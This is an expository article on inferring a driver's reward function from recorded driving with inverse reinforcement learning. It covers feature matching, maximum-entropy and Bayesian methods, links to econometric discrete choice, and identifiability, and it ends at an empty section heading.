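# Inferring a value function from observed expert driving

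## What a driving record shows and what it leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent wants, from a record of the agent's behavior. Driving has been one of its standard examples since the early 2000s. A car's sensors can capture nearly everything an expert driver does with the pedals and the wheel, but not what she was trying to achieve or how much delay she would accept for a little more safety, so researchers have to infer these from her driving.

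Learning to Drive, a public dataset that the company Yaak announced in March 2025, is a good example of such a record. According to Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school*, sixty electric cars from driving schools in 30 German cities collected the data over three years. Six cameras cover the surroundings. GPS gives position and heading, a motion sensor measures the car's dynamics, and the car's internal network supplies speed, pedals, steering angle, turn signal and gear, all at ten samples a second. Learners did some of the driving and instructors did the rest, each instructor having over 10,000 hours of teaching experience.

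The raw logs are, in Yaak's words, "void of any task or context information". Each episode comes with an instruction, such as to take the third exit from a roundabout, but software writes it afterwards using the GPS trace, a street map and a language model. Even the stated aim is therefore inferred from what the driver did, and an instructor who missed her exit would presumably get an instruction to take the exit she took. Yaak also treats the instructors' driving as optimal. The logs cannot confirm this, because driving is optimal only relative to some aim and the logs do not record the driver's aims.

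A driving record also leaves out the driver's beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans point out in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that actions depend on both beliefs and preferences, and that an observer sees neither. One of their examples is a person who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. Similarly, a driver may brake because she glimpsed a ball that no camera recorded, or fail to brake because she didn't see a cyclist who is visible in the footage.

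The same mismatch causes practical problems when a system learns from the record. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated expert drivers that ignore obstructions to their view and know what other vehicles are doing. Learners that had to imitate these experts from ordinary sensor data performed significantly worse because they had less information. *LEAD* notes that part of this gap concerns where the expert intends to go. The researchers could look up what these experts had known because the experts were programs, but nobody can do that with a human instructor.

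### One car following another

Suppose an expert is driving on a motorway at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a van. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the gap and the two speeds. The *action* is what the driver does, such as accelerating or braking by some amount. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action. If the van drops to 23 metres per second and the expert holds her speed, simple arithmetic shows that the gap shrinks by 0.2 metres every tenth of a second. The next state also depends on chance, since the van may brake or change lanes. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "when the gap is below 25 metres, brake gently nine times in ten". A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them.

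Picking those three numbers as the state is already a guess about the driver. Van Roy (2025) warns in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that a person may track a different state in her head from the one in the model, and base her preferences on that state. For example, the driver may remember that the van has been drifting in its lane for the last minute.

The *reward function* gives a score to each state and action, and stands for what the driver wants. A simple one for this case would be

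$$R(s,a) = -w_1\,\text{closeness}(s) - w_2\,\text{delay}(s) - w_3\,\text{harshness}(a).$$

Once closeness, delay and harshness are defined, a computer can calculate them from the log. The log does not contain the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, which are the driver's trade-offs.

Drivers also look ahead, so the model needs a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The expected total of discounted future reward, starting from state $s$ and following policy $\pi$, is

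$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

In a simple example, each step lasts a few seconds. The driver loses 1 point for every step she spends too close to the van, and 3 points for a single firm press on the brake that restores the gap for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, she loses $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ points by staying close forever, but only 4 by braking now: one for the present step and three for the brake. She therefore brakes. An impatient driver with $\gamma = 0.5$ loses only 2 points by staying close and still loses 4 by braking, so she stays where she is. But a patient driver with $\gamma = 0.9$ who minds closeness a fifth as much would also stay, since she loses 2 points by staying and 3.2 by braking, and her recording would be the same as the impatient driver's.

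In reinforcement learning, $V^{\pi}$ is called the *value function*. People also use "value function" loosely to mean what a driver wants, but the technical name for that is the *reward function*. Confusing the two is easy and harmful. For example, pressing the brake has a bad reward but leads to a state with a good value.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the ambiguity with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, and a helpful assistant would cook differently in the two cases. Their mathematical example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, which it rarely escapes. When it does, it passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward $M$, and then returns to the common state.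 The right policy is to continue through the intermediate state to the goal. Suppose a learned reward function gives the intermediate state a reward of $M/20$ because people evidently like to get there. If $M is large enough and escapes from the common state are rare enough, an agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the intermediate state. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible.

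Similarly, the expert may keep a 30-metre gap because she wants the gap itself, or only to avoid hitting the van. A system that mistakes the gap for an end in itself might keep 30 metres from the next car in a stationary queue. Marklund and colleagues derive this error for methods that learn from people's choices between short clips of behaviour but ignore that people judge a clip partly by where it leads. IRL on driving logs usually models a driver who plans ahead, so the error isn't built in, but it could still arise if the model gets the driver's horizon wrong.

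### Why infer a reward function at all

Some tasks have a reward function simple enough to write down without inferring it from expert behavior. In chess, as Van Roy observes, it takes one line: 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for everything else. Protecting the queen matters only as far as it helps to win. Driving has no such simple reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example of a task where it is hard to specify how to trade off the various things one wants.

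Attempts to write reward functions for driving support Abbeel and Ng. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to the reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. The sample included every such publication its authors had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and the paper reports "near-universal flaws". Because specialists wrote these functions for publication, the flaws are fair evidence that good driving is hard to put into a formula, but they don't show that inference from recordings does better.

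An engineer could also avoid reward functions and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each state, which is called *behavioural cloning*. Much of its appeal is that it needs only recordings and a standard learning algorithm. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares it with IRL using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert do so. With behavioural cloning, the robot learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has little information about what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. With IRL, it would look for what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and then plan new routes with the same features. A reward function can also work for a vehicle with different abilities. A loaded lorry that copied a small car's braking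 would stop too late, but it could use the car's reward function to work out its own braking.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, made the general case that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This is true of the right reward function, but if the inferred one contains errors, they transfer too. Suppose that the expert in the city took the fast roads because she knew them. A robot that had inferred a preference for high speed limits would match her routes there but choose quite different ones in a town where the roads she knew were slow.

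### Steinhardt's statement of the problem

Jacob Steinhardt described the general difficulty in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a 2017 blog post that the Alignment Forum reposted in 2018. Machine learning is very good at predicting a signal that it can check against data. Performance can break down when people want something else from the model, such as a scientific theory, the effect of an untried economic policy, or the values behind someone's choices. His example of inferring values is driving, where nobody observes the expert driver's value function (he uses the term loosely), so it has to be inferred implicitly from what the driver does.

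A quantity of this kind, which figures in the model and never appears in the data, is a *latent variable*. Write $x$ for the traffic situation, $y$ for the driver's action and $z$ for her reward function. The model then has the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x).$$

The driving log provides data only on the left-hand side. Behavioural cloning drops $z$ and fits the left-hand side directly, which economists call a reduced-form model. IRL keeps $z$ because its goal is to infer $z$. This requires a *behavioural model*, an assumed link from reward to action that specifies $p(y \mid z, x)$. The link could be perfect optimality, or noisy choice, in which the driver usually but not always picks the better action. Steinhardt cautions that naming a variable "the utility function" does not make it the person's utility function, and that her preferences may not even take the form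 of one.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its *predictive fit*, which is how well it predicts the expert's recorded actions, either in the data it learned from or in held-out data like it. If the driver braked gently and the model had given that action a probability of 0.8, that moment scores $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$. With a probability of 0.1, it would score −2.3. Averaging these scores over the recording gives a single measure of fit, which training increases.

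Steinhardt calls a model *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the actions, and *misspecified* if no setting does. If the model is well-specified and some technical conditions hold, maximising the fit recovers the correct $z$ as the data grow. Both requirements are a problem for driving. A model whose state consists of a gap and two speeds cannot match a driver who is also watching the brake lights three cars ahead. One of the technical conditions is *identifiability*, which means that unlimited data would single out one answer. This condition fails for the two drivers who hang back from braking behind the van.

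### Predicting, driving and valuing

People who study an expert driver may want to predict what she will do next, build a system that drives as well as she does, or learn what she cares about. It is not always clear from published results which of these was the goal. Steinhardt and Evans draw roughly the same distinctions: the goal is a policy similar to the human's in imitation learning, a good policy in apprenticeship learning, and the reward function in IRL.

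Predicting an expert's actions accurately is neither necessary nor sufficient for driving well. A system that keeps 45 metres behind a van where the expert keeps 30 predicts her badly at every moment, but may drive just as well or better. Another system could predict 99 of every 100 of her actions and still drive dangerously because it misses the emergency stop. A recording of the expert is enough to grade a system's predictions, but grading its driving requires letting it drive and seeing where its own actions take it.

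A learner can also match the expert's performance without knowing what she wants, as a short proof set out by Gammelli and colleagues shows. Assume that her reward is a weighted sum of measurable features like the ones in the formula above, with a weight vector of length at most 1. If the learner's expected discounted totals of those features lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its long-run reward also lies within $\varepsilon$ of hers, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's procedure works this way, and Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* reports them as stressing that the "reward function" it produces need not be the expert's actual one. The guarantee depends on the list of features being complete. If the expert also slows down to avoid splashing pedestrians, and no feature measures puddles, a learner that matches her on every listed feature may still splash them.

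*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and gave two uses for it, acquiring a skill and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Matching the expert's performance is enough for the first use on roads like those in the recordings. But the main argument for IRL over behavioural cloning was that a reward function can guide a car where the expert never drove. This holds only if the inferred reward agrees with the expert's in those places, so the argument depends on the third task, which can't be checked against any recording.

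Claims about what a driver values can't be checked against a known true answer, so much depends on the kind of evidence behind them. Proofs establish what unlimited data could settle under stated assumptions. In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward function and can check whether the method finds it, but the simulated driver resembles a human only as closely as its program allows. Reward functions fitted to recorded driving concern real people, whose true reward functions are unknown. Driving tests measure how well a system drives. Outside the driving record, surveys record what drivers say they want and traffic law sets out what they owe to others, but what motivates them at the wheel may differ from both.

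## How a reward function is computed from recorded driving

The classic methods for inferring a driver's reward function assume that it is a weighted sum, like the formula for the driver following the van:

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a).$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a *feature*, such as speed, the gap to the car ahead, or whether the car is in the middle lane. Its weight is positive if the driver likes it and negative if she dislikes it. For motorway driving, Abbeel and Ng list keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. The engineer chooses the features and estimates their weights from the recordings.

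Planning software already uses such a function in the form of a cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes trajectory planning as choosing the controls for the next $N$ steps that minimise a total cost, subject to the car's dynamics and the space free of obstacles. The planner is given this cost, but IRL has to infer it from recorded driving. Most of the methods below do this by running the planner's calculation many times and adjusting the cost's weights until the result resembles the recording.

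Resemblance usually means having the same *feature totals*. For a policy $\pi$ these are

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

one discounted total for each feature. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected total reward of a policy is simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The expert's own totals, $\mu_E$, are averages over her demonstrations. With three features, a thousand hours of her driving come down to three numbers.

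### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy whose feature totals are close to the expert's. It works like this:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

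Suppose there are two features, keeping up a good speed and keeping a safe distance, each scored between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, neither feature's discounted total can exceed 10. Suppose the expert's totals are (6, 7) and the first policy is to stay parked, which scores (0, 10). The weights that most favour the expert over the parked car point in the direction (6, −3), so the first guess is that she likes speed and dislikes safe distances. The best policy for those weights is to drive fast and tailgate, which scores (10, 0). In the next round, the blend of parking and tailgating closest to the expert scores (4.5, 5.5). The direction from there to the expert is (1.5, 1.5), so the second guess is that she cares equally about both features. Suppose the best policy for equal weights scores (6.5, 7.5). A blend of the three policies now matches the expert's totals, so the margin is zero and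 the algorithm stops.

The algorithm then returns its collection of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, which here would surely be the sensible one. Otherwise, the algorithm can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trip. To reproduce (6, 7) exactly, the car would drive sensibly on 75% of trips, stay parked on about 14% and tailgate on about 11%. This mixture scores exactly as well as the expert on any weighted sum of the two features, even though it includes tailgating.

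Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and the limit depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. They also bound the number of demonstrations $m$ it needs. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's performance with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

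This gives about 2,900 demonstrations for three features, $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of 1 point out of a possible 10, and 95% confidence. That is a worst-case figure, so fewer may be enough. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the performance guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

These guarantees cover performance, not recovery of the expert's reward function. In the example, the last weights the algorithm tried were equal, but the mixture would match the expert just as well if she cared about safe distances ten times as much as speed. The algorithm uses the weights only to find its next policy.

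### Choosing among the policies that match

Many mixtures of policies can have the expert's feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no principled reason to prefer one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed a way to choose in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), which they developed to model the routes of taxi drivers. Among the probability distributions over trajectories that match the totals, their method selects the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons not based on the features.

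Write $\zeta$ for a trajectory and $f_\zeta$ for its feature totals. The problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\mu_E,\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1.$$

Attach a multiplier to each constraint, $w$ for the feature totals and $\lambda$ for the probabilities, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero. This gives $-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + w\cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0$, so

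$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\zeta'} e^{w\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

A trajectory's probability therefore rises exponentially with its reward. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and one with a reward one point higher is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely.

In this derivation, the weights are multipliers that enforce a constraint, and no step refers to what a driver wants. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that interpreting these multipliers as the weights of a reward function is "(somewhat) justified" because the resulting equations closely resemble the standard ones for planning with a reward.

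It remains to find the $w$ that makes the totals match. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

$$L(w) = w\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(w).$$

Differentiating $\log Z(w)$ gives $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta$, the feature totals that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(w) = \mu_E - \mu_w,$$

the expert's feature totals minus the model's. It is zero exactly when the two match. If the model brakes harshly more often than the expert does, the weight on harsh braking goes down, and if it brakes harshly less often, the weight goes up. As long as actions have certain outcomes, $L$ has no false peaks to get stuck on.

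Maximum-entropy IRL finds the reward weights that best predict the recorded actions and returns them as the driver's reward function. When outcomes are certain, the log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so the method maximises the same predictive score that Steinhardt warns against relying on.

### When the outcome depends on chance

On a road map, turning left reliably puts the car on the road to the left, but in traffic the result of an action also depends on what other people do. The 2008 method can then give badly wrong results.

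Suppose a driver can pull out into a gap that will stay open with probability 0.1. She gains 5 points if it stays open, loses 5 if it closes, and scores 0 if she stays put, so pulling out is worth −4 points on average. The 2008 method multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its outcomes, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Pulling out then gets a weight of $0.1e^{5}+0.9e^{-5}\approx 14.8$, against 1 for staying put, so the model predicts that she will pull out 94% of the time. It treats her as if she could choose the lucky outcome in exchange for a deduction of $-\log 0.1 = 2.3$ points.

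Making the closed gap a thousand times worse would barely change this prediction, because the bad outcome already contributes almost nothing to the sum. If a driver sensibly stays put, fitting this model to her behavior would have to assign very little value to getting past, even though she may care a lot about getting past and stay put because the odds are poor.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by maximising only the entropy of the driver's actions, each conditioned on what she could know at the time. In effect, the model driver maximises her expected reward plus a bonus for randomising. In a state where action $a$ leads to an expected total of $Q(a)$, she picks the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise $\sum_a\pi(a)\,(Q(a)-\log\pi(a))$. The solution is $\pi(a)\propto e^{Q(a)}$, which is *softmax choice*: better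 actions are exponentially more likely. The maximum itself is $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. Applying this at every step, with discounting as Gleave and Toyer write it, gives

$$Q(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a],$$
$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

For the uncertain gap, $Q$ is now −4 for pulling out and 0 for staying put, so the model driver pulls out 1.8% of the time.

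The full procedure starts from arbitrary weights and repeats three steps:

1. **Backward pass.** Start at the last moment of the planning horizon and work back to the present, computing $Q$ and $V$ for every state. This gives the policy for the current weights.
2. **Forward pass.** Start from the states in which the demonstrations began, follow that policy, and add up how often it reaches each state and takes each action. Multiplying by the features gives the model's totals.
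3. **Weight update.** Replace $w$ with $w+\alpha(\mu_E-\mu_w)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size, and return to the backward pass unless the totals already match.

Gleave and Toyer prove that, for a linear reward, this loop also increases the log-probability of the expert's actions, provided there is enough data for the recorded transitions to reflect the true transition probabilities. The same update works for a neural network reward function, with the network's gradient in place of the features. The feature-matching justification no longer applies in that case, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

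Ziebart and colleagues also prove in the 2010 paper that the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest possible worst-case prediction loss across all the ways an expert with these feature totals could behave. This is a good reason to use it for forecasting what a driver will do. The method is still current. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents and describes the chosen policy as the least biased explanation of the data. But the entropy is that of the actions, so "least biased" applies to the predicted driving, not to the weights.

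The backward pass requires the transition probabilities, including how other drivers will respond, and must cover every state. A gap and two speeds with 100 possible values each give a million states, and adding the gap and speed of one more car gives ten billion. Later methods, such as adversarial IRL, therefore learn from sampled driving instead of running the exact calculation.

### The same formula in economics

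Economists had derived the softmax formula in a different way two decades earlier. *Dynamic discrete choice* is a branch of econometrics that infers people's preferences from a series of choices, usually to predict how they would respond to a new policy such as a tax. John Rust's 1987 model extended Daniel McFadden's earlier work on one-off choices to people who plan ahead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains how close the two fields are.

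In Rust's model, the reward for each action is $R(s,a)+\epsilon(a)$. The driver knows the shock $\epsilon(a)$ and the analyst doesn't. She always takes the action with the highest total, including the shock, so there is nothing random about her choice from her own point of view. To the analyst, who sees two apparently identical situations end differently, it looks random. If the shocks are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution with scale $\sigma$, the probability of each action works out as

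$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}},$$

which for $\sigma=1$ is the maximum-causal-entropy policy. Even the values agree. A driver with two equally good options has a soft value $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ points higher than a driver with only one of them. In the entropy model this is her bonus for randomising, and in Rust's model it is the gain from being able to pick whichever option has the better shock that day.

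The estimation procedures are similar too. Rust's *nested fixed point* algorithm searches over the weights in an outer loop and re-solves the driver's planning problem in an inner one. Economists also have a shortcut, due to Hotz and Miller, that could save a lot of computing. It first estimates directly from the data how often people take each action in each state. If the reward is linear, it can then solve a set of linear equations once instead of re-planning for every trial value of the weights. The resulting weights are somewhat less precise, because they inherit errors from the estimated frequencies.

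Rawat and Rust call the models only nearly equivalent because the match depends on assumptions about the shocks. One assumption is that, given the observed state, the shock at each step is unrelated to the last. They describe this as restrictive and say it is made for computational convenience. It is especially awkward for a driving log with ten samples a second. A driver who can see that the road is clear beyond a lorry, which the log can't show, will still see it a tenth of a second later, so the shocks at the two steps are related.

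The formula doesn't explain why the driver's choices vary. In Rust's model, they vary because of factors the observer cannot see. In the entropy model, they vary because she prefers some randomness, though Rawat and Rust remark that it isn't clear why people should care about the entropy of their own choices. Gleave and Toyer use the entropy bonus to represent people's random mistakes.

Suppose a driver stays behind a slow car four times in five and overtakes the fifth time. If she overtook because she could see a long clear stretch of road, she was right every time, and an automated car that always stays behind lacks information she had. If overtaking was a mistake, the automated car drives better than she did. Both explanations give the recorded actions the same probability, so an engineer can't use predictive fit to choose between them.

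### A worked example: stay or overtake

A driver comes up behind a slow car and chooses whether to stay or to overtake. If she stays, she loses $T$ seconds, and each second lowers her reward by $w_{\text{time}}$ points. If she overtakes, she loses no time but takes one unit of risk, which lowers her reward by $w_{\text{risk}}$ points. One unit of risk is the risk of one such manoeuvre. Assume the model is right: she knows $T$, the risk is the same each time, the choice has no later consequences, and her choices follow the softmax formula with $\sigma=1$.

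The formula has a convenient property. The logarithm of the odds between two actions is the difference between their values, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{stay})}{P(\text{overtake})}=w_{\text{risk}}-w_{\text{time}}T.$$

Suppose the recordings show that she stays 80% of the time when $T$ is 4 seconds, and 50% of the time when it is 10 seconds. The odds are 4 to 1 in the first case and even in the second, which gives two equations:

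$$w_{\text{risk}}-4\,w_{\text{time}}=\log 4=1.386,\qquad w_{\text{risk}}-10\,w_{\text{time}}=\log 1=0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $6\,w_{\text{time}}=1.386$, so $w_{\text{time}}=0.231$ and $w_{\text{risk}}=2.31$. The driver treats the risk of one overtaking manoeuvre as equivalent to 10 seconds of delay. The weights are in units of the noise, so doubling both weights and $\sigma$ would leave every probability the same. The 10-second figure does not depend on that unit.

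The gradient loop reaches the same answer. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of each kind of encounter and both weights start at zero, so the model driver chooses each of its two options with probability one half.

| | Driver | Model, weights at zero | Model, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay per encounter | 4.1 s | 3.5 s | 4.1 s |
| Share of encounters in which she overtakes | 35% | 50% | 35% |
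| Average log-probability of her choices | – | −0.693 | −0.597 |

The driver overtakes less than the coin-tosser, so the first update raises $w_{\text{risk}}$. She also accepts more delay, so the same update pushes $w_{\text{time}}$ below zero, which would mean she prefers delay. Once $w_{\text{risk}}$ has risen enough, the model stays behind more often than she does and accumulates too much delay, so the updates start to raise $w_{\text{time}}$. The weights settle at 0.231 and 2.31, where both of the model's totals match hers and the fit is best.

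If the log contains only the 4-second encounters, there is one equation, $w_{\text{risk}}=1.386+4\,w_{\text{time}}$, with two unknowns. A driver who doesn't mind delay, with $w_{\text{time}}=0$ and $w_{\text{risk}}=1.386$, stays 80% of the time. So does a very impatient driver with $w_{\text{time}}=1$ and $w_{\text{risk}}=5.386$, who treats the risk as equivalent to only 5.4 seconds of delay. Both pairs of weights fit any number of 4-second encounters equally well. At 10 seconds, the first driver would still stay 80% of the time, but the second would stay only 1%.

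The 10-second encounters alone give the equation $w_{\text{risk}}=10\,w_{\text{time}}$. For a driver who cares about risk or time, this determines the ratio of the two weights but not how strongly she cares. The equation also allows both weights to be zero, in which case the driver chooses either option with equal probability, whatever the delay.

Two values of $T$ determine both weights but don't test the model, because almost any two percentages would fit perfectly with some pair of weights, though $w_{\text{time}}$ might have to be negative. A third value would test the model, since the fitted weights predict that she will stay 20% of the time when the delay is 16 seconds.

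### Keeping a range of answers

The percentages in the example were exact, and real ones come from a limited number of encounters. With ten at each delay, the standard error of $w_{\text{time}}$ would be about 0.17, nearly as large as the estimate of 0.23. *Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, reports this uncertainty instead of a single answer. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before seeing any driving. It then multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward function and rescales the results to sum to 1:

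$$p(R\mid\text{demonstrations})\propto p(\text{demonstrations}\mid R)\,p(R).$$

The result is called the *posterior*. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting one: demonstrations are always limited, and several reward functions may explain the behaviour equally well however many demonstrations there are. With only 4-second encounters, for instance, the posterior would stretch along the whole line $w_{\text{risk}}=1.386+4\,w_{\text{time}}$, and more such recordings would narrow it around the line without shortening it. The prior alone would determine how the probability is distributed along the line.

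An algorithm can also rely on an unstated prior. Rawat and Rust cite Ramachandran and Amir's result that Ng and Russell's original algorithm of 2000 gives the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most states.

Bayesian IRL usually applies the softmax formula to the value of each action, assuming that the driver will act perfectly afterwards. The model therefore includes noise in her current choice but ignores future noise when valuing her options, which affects the probabilities of routes when one choice leads to others. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, in which the driver first chooses between route 3 and a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. The Bayesian model gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. They consider this a flaw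 in the Bayesian model because, in their view, routes with equal rewards should be equally likely. But if routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a car park they pass, most people would say there are really two routes, and 50% for route 3 looks about right.

The main obstacle has been computing time. The original method draws samples from the posterior and has to solve the driver's planning problem again and again, which limits it to small problems. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by inferring a distribution over the values $Q^*(s,a)$ of the best possible driving after each action. One subtraction then turns values into rewards,

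$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

whereas going from rewards to values requires a full planning run. They tested the method on grid worlds, a simulated motorway and two Atari games, and describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. It fits the posterior only in situations for which it has data. They therefore recommend adding some driving that did not come from the expert, because an estimate of uncertainty is most useful in the places where she never went.

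## Theory: which reward functions fit the same driving equally well

Assume that the softmax model is exactly right and that the recordings never run out. If the driver keeps returning to every situation and trying every action there, the share of times she takes each action converges to her true probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, and the observed transition frequencies converge to the true transition probabilities. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) use this to split IRL into estimating the policy, which is ordinary statistics, and inferring the reward function from the policy. They show that even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine a single reward function, so more recordings cannot remove this ambiguity.

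### Fewer equations than unknowns

With $\sigma=1$, as in the overtaking example, the log-odds between two actions equal the difference between their values $Q(s,a)$. Rawat and Rust point out that we can recover only these differences from the choice probabilities. Adding 10 to the value of every action in some state would not change the driver's behavior. Each $Q$ also combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of what follows, so a driver who usually brakes may do so because she likes braking or because she dislikes what happens when she doesn't.

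Cao and colleagues calculate that even a perfect record of the expert's action probabilities leaves $n$ numbers in the reward function undetermined, one for each state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the record supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. In the car-following model with a million states and, say, five actions, four million independent numbers would have to determine five million rewards.

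One reward function always fits:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

We can check this by assuming that every state has a value of zero. Then $Q(s,a)$ is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the soft value is $\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\log 1=0$, as assumed, and the softmax formula returns $\pi$. For the driver who stays behind a slow car 80% of the time, $\hat r$ is −0.22 for staying and −1.61 for overtaking. These are the predictive scores that a perfect forecaster would get for the same two actions, and they don't measure time or risk.

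An engineer could train a policy by behavioural cloning, take the logarithm of its probabilities, and present the result, $\hat r$, as the driver's values. No test of predictive fit would count against it. But $\hat r$ is generally not the true reward, because the reward it assigns to an action also includes the value of what the driver expects to happen later.

### Potential shaping

Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define

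$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s,a]-h(s).$$

The modified reward subtracts $h(s)$ when the driver acts in state $s$ and adds the discounted $h(s')$ expected from the next state $s'$. Over a trip, these terms cancel on average, because the amount added for the next state equals, after discounting, the amount subtracted once she reaches it. Only $-h(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and her actions can't change it.

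To prove that her behaviour stays the same, try $V_h=V-h$ as the new value function. Then

$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')-h(s')\mid s,a]=Q(s,a)-h(s).$$

The Q-value of every action in state $s$ shifts by the same amount, so the action probabilities don't change. The soft value shifts by that amount too, which confirms the guess. Setting $h=V$ turns $r_h$ into $Q-V=\log\pi$, so the log-policy reward belongs to this family.

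Ng, Harada and Russell described this transformation in 1999 and called $h$ a *shaping potential*. Cao and colleagues prove the converse for softmax drivers. If the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fixed, every reward function that produces the observed policy has this form. The family of these reward functions has one free number per state, which matches the shortfall in the count above.

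A driver who always took the action she thinks best would reveal even less, since her recordings would not show how much better she thinks it is than the alternatives. A softmax driver sometimes takes worse actions, and how often she takes each one shows how much worse she considers it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out the remaining ambiguity for both perfectly optimal behaviour and noisy choice.

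### A dry road and a wet road

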